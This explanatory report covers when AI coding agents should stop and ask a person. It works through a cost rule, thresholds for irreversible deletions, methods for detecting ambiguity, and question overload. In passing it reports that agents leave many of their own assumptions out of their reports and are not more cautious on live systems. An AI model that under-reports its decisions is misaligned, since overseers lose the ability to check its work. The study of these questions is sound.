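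A team could also save its conversations and reconstruct the reasons later. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) describes a system that does this using commits and transcripts of developers' sessions with agents. Its reconstructed reasons scored 0.83 out of 1 for sufficiency on one young codebase of about 50,000 lines. Saving conversations takes little extra writing, but it can't capture what the finance colleague knows if she never talks to the agent.

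### Which questions no longer need a colleague

Retrieval works well when a complete answer exists and the agent can reach it. The agent that Chen and colleagues used solved 93% of 344 public programming tasks when it had unrestricted access to the web, often by finding the original developers' fix. It solved 73% when those sources were blocked.

Agents can use written records to answer most questions about what the code does, who changed it, which ticket a change belongs to, and what a current document requires. They can also find answers that a colleague has already written down. They are less certain to learn why developers made a decision. An agent has a fair chance of finding the reasons in an open-source project whose developers argue in public, but a worse chance in an office where people settle designs in conversation.

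Recorded calls may supply some facts that a developer would otherwise have to get from a colleague. Four of the hidden-fact questions in *Era by Eon* depended on a remark in a call, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered them correctly in all 12 attempts with one of its two harnesses. In one question, a customer's contract showed no discount for poor service, but a salesperson had promised one on a call and admitted that it wasn't in the paperwork. The benchmark counts a 15% discount as the correct answer. At a real company, finance might dispute whether the promise was binding, and searching the records couldn't settle that dispute.

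Records also can't supply a decision that nobody has made, or permission from somebody who hasn't given it. For "inactive", the agent can collect earlier definitions and count the customers each reading would affect. That would give the manager a clearer choice, but she still has to make it. Even if the agent finds the finance colleague's remark in chat, someone in finance still has to settle the details.

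## When an agent should stop and ask a person

When the code and records don't fill a gap in the requirements, an agent can ask a person or act on its assumption. Asking takes somebody's time and may delay the work, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss on average.

Let p be the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, and L the loss that a correct answer would avoid. An agent that goes ahead loses p × L on average. An agent that asks pays c, the cost of asking and waiting, and gets a usable answer with probability q. If it gets none, it goes ahead anyway and still risks the loss, so its average total is c + (1 − q) × p × L. Asking is cheaper when

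p × q × L > c

Suppose the manager always gives a usable answer (q = 1), a wrong reading of the deletion ticket would take ten hours to fix, and asking takes a quarter of an hour. The agent should ask whenever p is above 0.25/10, or 2.5%. Even an agent that is 95% sure of its reading (p = 5%) should ask. If only half of the manager's answers are usable, the threshold doubles to 5%.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version. For each possible answer to a question, the agent estimates how much better its best action would be if it knew that answer. It then averages over the answers and subtracts a penalty for asking. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 settings. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" leaves out L, so someone has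 to retune it for each kind of task. None of the tests involved code.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can also change what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that is certain what "inactive" means may still need to ask for permission to run the deletion.

### What a wrong guess would cost

L includes only the damage that asking first would prevent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares asking first with acting and then trying again after the user corrects the agent. If the manager would spot a mistake immediately and the agent could fix it in minutes, L is a few minutes.

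The thresholds below again use q = 1 and c = 0.25 hours, with invented values for L.

| What the agent is about to do | L in hours | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a query that nobody will run before reading it | 0.5 | 50% |
| Hide accounts that the shop can restore for 30 days | 5 | 5% |
| Erase accounts permanently | 1,000 | 0.025% |

The last threshold is one chance in 4,000. No agent can estimate its own doubt that precisely, so a team should require a person's approval before any permanent deletion. Making the deletion reversible raises the threshold by a factor of 200, so the agent asks the manager many fewer questions. But this helps only if somebody notices the mistake within the 30 days, and nobody can take back the warning emails.

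Agents don't seem to adjust for L on their own, since those that Ji and colleagues tested were no more cautious on live systems.

### Estimating doubt

The rule's weak point is the agent's estimate of p. An agent that reads "inactive" as "no login" without considering another meaning sets p to zero, so it won't ask, however large L is. Even an agent that notices the other meaning may not ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can recognise an ambiguous request when prompted to look for ambiguity, but often answer it directly anyway. Giving them retrieved documents made this worse, which is a concern for agents that search the records before deciding whether to ask.

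One way to estimate p is to write several solutions independently and check whether their results differ. ClarifyGPT, for example, has a model write several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks a question if the outputs differ. But the outputs can also differ because one of the programs has a bug.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions instead. A model lists possible questions and discards any that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and three programs for each answer. The method keeps a question only if at least two of the three programs for each answer agree, and the two sets of programs give different results on some input. Requiring agreement makes it unlikely that a bug in one program will be mistaken for a gap in the request.

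Another approach, tested in *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), uses one agent to write code and a second to look for missing information. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified with details removed, the pair solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. A blog post about the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask and 70.4% for one with the full description. The pair therefore closed 94% of the gap between those two results, and the single agent that could ask closed 41%.

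Fang and colleagues compared these methods on their earlier benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench. The figures are averages over four models, with at most five questions per problem.

| How the agent decides to ask | Questions that target a gap | Gaps it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides by itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| A second agent looks for gaps (*Ask or Assume?*) | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| Programs disagree (ClarifyGPT) | 16.6% | 28.3% |
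| Alternative answers change the program (CONTRA) | 45.4% | 38.0% |

The second agent helped much less here than on SWE-bench. It probably has more information to use in a real code base, where it can follow what the coding agent has found and tried.

CONTRA roughly doubled the share of gaps the models asked about, but barely improved their code. With GPT-5.5, the share rose from 15% to 37%, while the share of problems solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%, a difference that could be chance. Models guess many of this benchmark's gaps correctly, so many of the extra questions probably had a low p and were not worth asking, even if they were relevant.

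Agreement between solutions can also be misleading. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, describes two tasks in which every solution it examined followed one reasonable reading of the instructions and the official solution followed another. A method that looks for disagreement would have found none. The same thing happens in a team when every member misreads a word in the same way. CONTRA can avoid this problem by forcing two answers, but only if the model generates the question.

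An agent should also consider what kind of doubt it has before asking a person. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own output. If an agent isn't sure how to write a date comparison, it should run a test rather than ask the manager. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation using only prompts, and its method outperformed earlier ones. The researchers tested it on shopping and household requests from which they had removed a detail, such as a colour or the place to put a mug. Such omissions are much easier to notice than an unwritten finance rule.

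A team that can't change the model can still change its instructions, but how much this helps depends on the coding agent. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told agents that they would fail unless they asked questions, and that hints in the code were no substitute for an answer. Codex's pass rate on HiL-Bench rose from 7% to 53%, while Claude Code's reached only 12%. In ordinary work, where an agent can fill many gaps by itself, the same instructions would make it ask about things it could have looked up.

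### Training on which questions help

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) bases its training reward on which missing information does the most harm and which questions users can answer.

The researchers began with 112 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench that experts had marked as badly incomplete, and found six kinds of missing information. They then had GPT-5 rewrite 500 complete reports, leaving out different kinds of information each time. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. To estimate how much each kind of missing information contributed to the drop, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution across all combinations of factors.

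| Missing information | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Error messages and other details of the failure | 34% |
| How to implement the change | 18% |
| Software versions and settings | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | 11% |
| Outside references, such as documentation | 7% |

The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is only a tendency. The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of information is most often missing. Its table has error details (65% of reports), but its text has expected behaviour. The ranking suits bug reports, where an error message can lead the agent to the faulty file. But the deletion ticket has no error, and everything unclear about it concerns expected behaviour.

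The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error trace or naming a version. Unanswerable ones were about the program's internals, such as the order its parts run in. As models asked more questions, the share that were answerable fell and success levelled off.

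They then trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write the questions. Its reward had four equal parts, for questions that the report didn't already answer, that weren't generic, that the user could answer, and that concerned the more harmful kinds of missing information. On 250 incomplete reports, the same coding agent then did as follows:

| Who wrote the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
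|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 41.6% | – |

A much smaller model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. That result is useful, but the model's three-task lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean anything by itself. The questions closed 75% of the difference in performance between having no answers and having the complete report.

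Success fell to 24.4% without the reward for answerable questions and to 32.0% without the reward for harmful gaps. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions hurt the agent's performance, but their own figures make this doubtful. Removing the reward for answerable questions lowered the share of such questions only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano solved more tasks with the same 34%.

The 37% can also serve as a rough value for q. If L is ten hours and c is a quarter of an hour, using this value raises the threshold for p from 2.5% to 6.7%. However, the simulated user could answer only from the written report, and a real user may know more or less than the report contains.

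### Early or late in the work

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They supplied the missing information in 84 tasks after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

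| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with online tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% |
| Data source, short tasks with online tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| Data source, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

An answer about the goal had lost nearly all its value by halfway through the tool tasks. According to the abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but in the table's code-repair results, even an answer 90% of the way through helped. An agent can rewrite its code before submitting it, so less of its early work is final. The code-repair figures come from only 18 tasks, and some are higher than the agents' results with complete instructions, so the smaller differences are noise.

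The same researchers let three models ask questions freely in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

For the deletion ticket, the agent should read the code briefly and then ask what the deletion is for. It can ask about exceptions later, as long as it asks before anything runs. Answers about constraints may also help less overall than answers about goals or context. Huang and colleagues estimated that, on their AM-Bench tasks, answers would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and 8 when the context was unclear, but would raise compliance with unclear constraints by only 4.5.

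### Who gets the question, and what the agent does meanwhile

The manager probably can't answer a question about the finance rule, but she may well be able to say who decides which customer records the company has to keep. A team could also write down who decides what, for example that finance decides on anything that deletes customer data. None of the experiments here tests whether an agent would find the right colleague.

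Grouping questions saves time because part of c is the interruption itself, which is the same for one question or five. Suppose an interruption takes ten minutes and each answer takes five. Five questions then take 75 minutes if asked separately and 35 if asked together. The agent should ask a question about the goal right away rather than wait to group it with others, because it would be building on a guess in the meantime. It should send each group to one person, keep the group to one subject, and number the questions so that the person can answer them separately.

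The agent can lower c by doing other work while it waits, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does in Codex. It could define "inactive" in one place in the code, so that it would have to change only one line whichever answer it gets.

If nobody replies within a set time, the agent can go ahead with reversible work and state its assumption, but it should hold off on any permanent deletion and report that it is waiting.

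### Showing a prototype or listing the assumptions

An agent can produce a prototype with little effort and let people object to it, instead of asking first. In the shop, the prototype could be a list of the accounts that tonight's run would delete. The manager might recognise a customer on the list who pays every month, but she would probably not notice a closed account that finance needs.

Working this way is already common. In the real sessions of *SWE-chat*, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts. Many of those objections concerned plain mistakes, so better questions would have prevented only some of them. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests agents with simulated users who inspect and correct the work, and these users sent about seven messages per task. Each round of correction takes a person's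 time, as answering a question does. No experiment here compares corrections with questions on the same tasks.

An agent can also finish the work and list what it assumed. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that does this. One process collects the decisions the agent mentions in its report, and another looks for unstated decisions by comparing the request with the changed code. In 40 small tasks, the two processes found 262 decisions, and 116 (44%) came only from the second. An agent's own list is therefore likely to leave out many of its assumptions. The plugin also raised from 3% to 46% the share of reported decisions that came with an explanation of what was unclear, what the agent chose and what the alternative was.

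For some decisions, the plugin writes a test that passes with the agent's choice and fails with the alternative, so a reviewer can see exactly what the choice changes. The team should keep the test only after confirming the choice, because otherwise the test may enforce a wrong assumption.

Nobody tested whether developers read these lists or catch wrong assumptions in them. To see how this could affect the rule, suppose an entry takes two minutes to read and readers catch half of the wrong assumptions. Each one they catch takes an hour to correct, and each one they miss takes the full ten hours. On average, listing an assumption then takes 0.033 + 5.5p hours, asking takes 0.25 hours, and staying silent takes 10p hours. Staying silent takes the least time if p is below 0.7%, listing takes the least from there to 3.9%, and asking takes the least above that.

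If readers catch only one wrong assumption in ten, listing assumptions never saves the most time. The plugin found between six and seven decisions per task, so at two minutes each, reading them all would take about as long as answering a question. A list also can't prevent a permanent deletion that runs before anyone reads it.

### Tired people and wrong answers

If an agent asks too many questions, people may stop reading them or approve everything to get rid of them. This lowers q in the rule, the chance that a question gets a usable answer. Thirty questions with a q of 0.3 bring only as many usable answers as ten with a q of 0.9, which is nine on average.

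The closest evidence comes from customer service and shopping. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators mostly found the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring. The length of the questions made little difference. A question seemed worthwhile if the agent needed the answer, only the user could supply it, and the user hadn't already done so. The annotators only read the conversations, so the study doesn't show how real users behave after a week of questions.

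Zhang and colleagues also limited eight models to one, two or three questions per task. A limit of one question reduced the burden on users by 73%, but kept only 49% of the improvement that unlimited questions had brought. With two questions, these figures were 52% and 71%, and with three they were 36% and 80%. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. A strict limit is therefore more effective at reducing the burden, but it can block the most important question, so a team that sets one should exempt questions about permanent actions.

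The person may also give a wrong answer. Let e be the chance of that, and suppose the agent always follows the answer. Asking then replaces an error rate of p with an error rate of e, so it pays only if (p − e) × L > c, or

p > e + c/L

Li and colleagues' simulated client gave a wrong first reply about 7% of the time. Setting e to 7% raises the threshold for asking from 2.5% to 9.5%. Asking a person who is wrong more often than the agent makes things worse, however little effort the question takes. The agent can guard against wrong answers by checking them against the records and showing the person any conflict. If a manager approves everything, her answer is wrong as often as the agent's own assumption, so e equals p and asking her doesn't help.

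### One person, many agents

According to the blog post about *Ask or Assume?*, the pair of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, with an average of 3.06 questions when it asked, or about 2.1 per task. At that rate, a manager supervising ten agents that each finish four tasks a day would get about 84 questions a day. If each question took 15 minutes, the manager would need 21 hours to answer them all.

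Grouping the questions helps, but answering all 84 in two sittings would still take her more than seven hours, at five minutes per answer and ten minutes lost per sitting. If she can spare two hours, she can answer 20. With Kimi K2.6 in place of Claude, the same method asked 7.6 questions per task, which would come to 303 a day, and also solved 69.4% of tasks. The researchers deliberately removed information from these tasks, so ordinary tickets may lead to fewer questions.

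Once the manager has no time left, a new question has to save more work than the question it displaces, not just more than the quarter of an hour it takes. If the least valuable of her 20 answers saves two hours of work on average, a new question has to save more than that. With L = 10 hours and q = 1, the threshold for p rises from 2.5% to 20%. An agent can't work this out without information about the other nine agents' questions, so the team needs one shared queue, sorted by p × q × L.

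The queue can also merge duplicate questions. If four agents need to know what "inactive" means, the manager should answer once and the answer should go into the records. When a question doesn't reach her, the agent can go ahead with reversible work and list its assumption, but it has to wait before taking a permanent action. If the waiting list keeps growing, the team has more agents than it can supervise, and it should run fewer of them or give more people the authority to answer.
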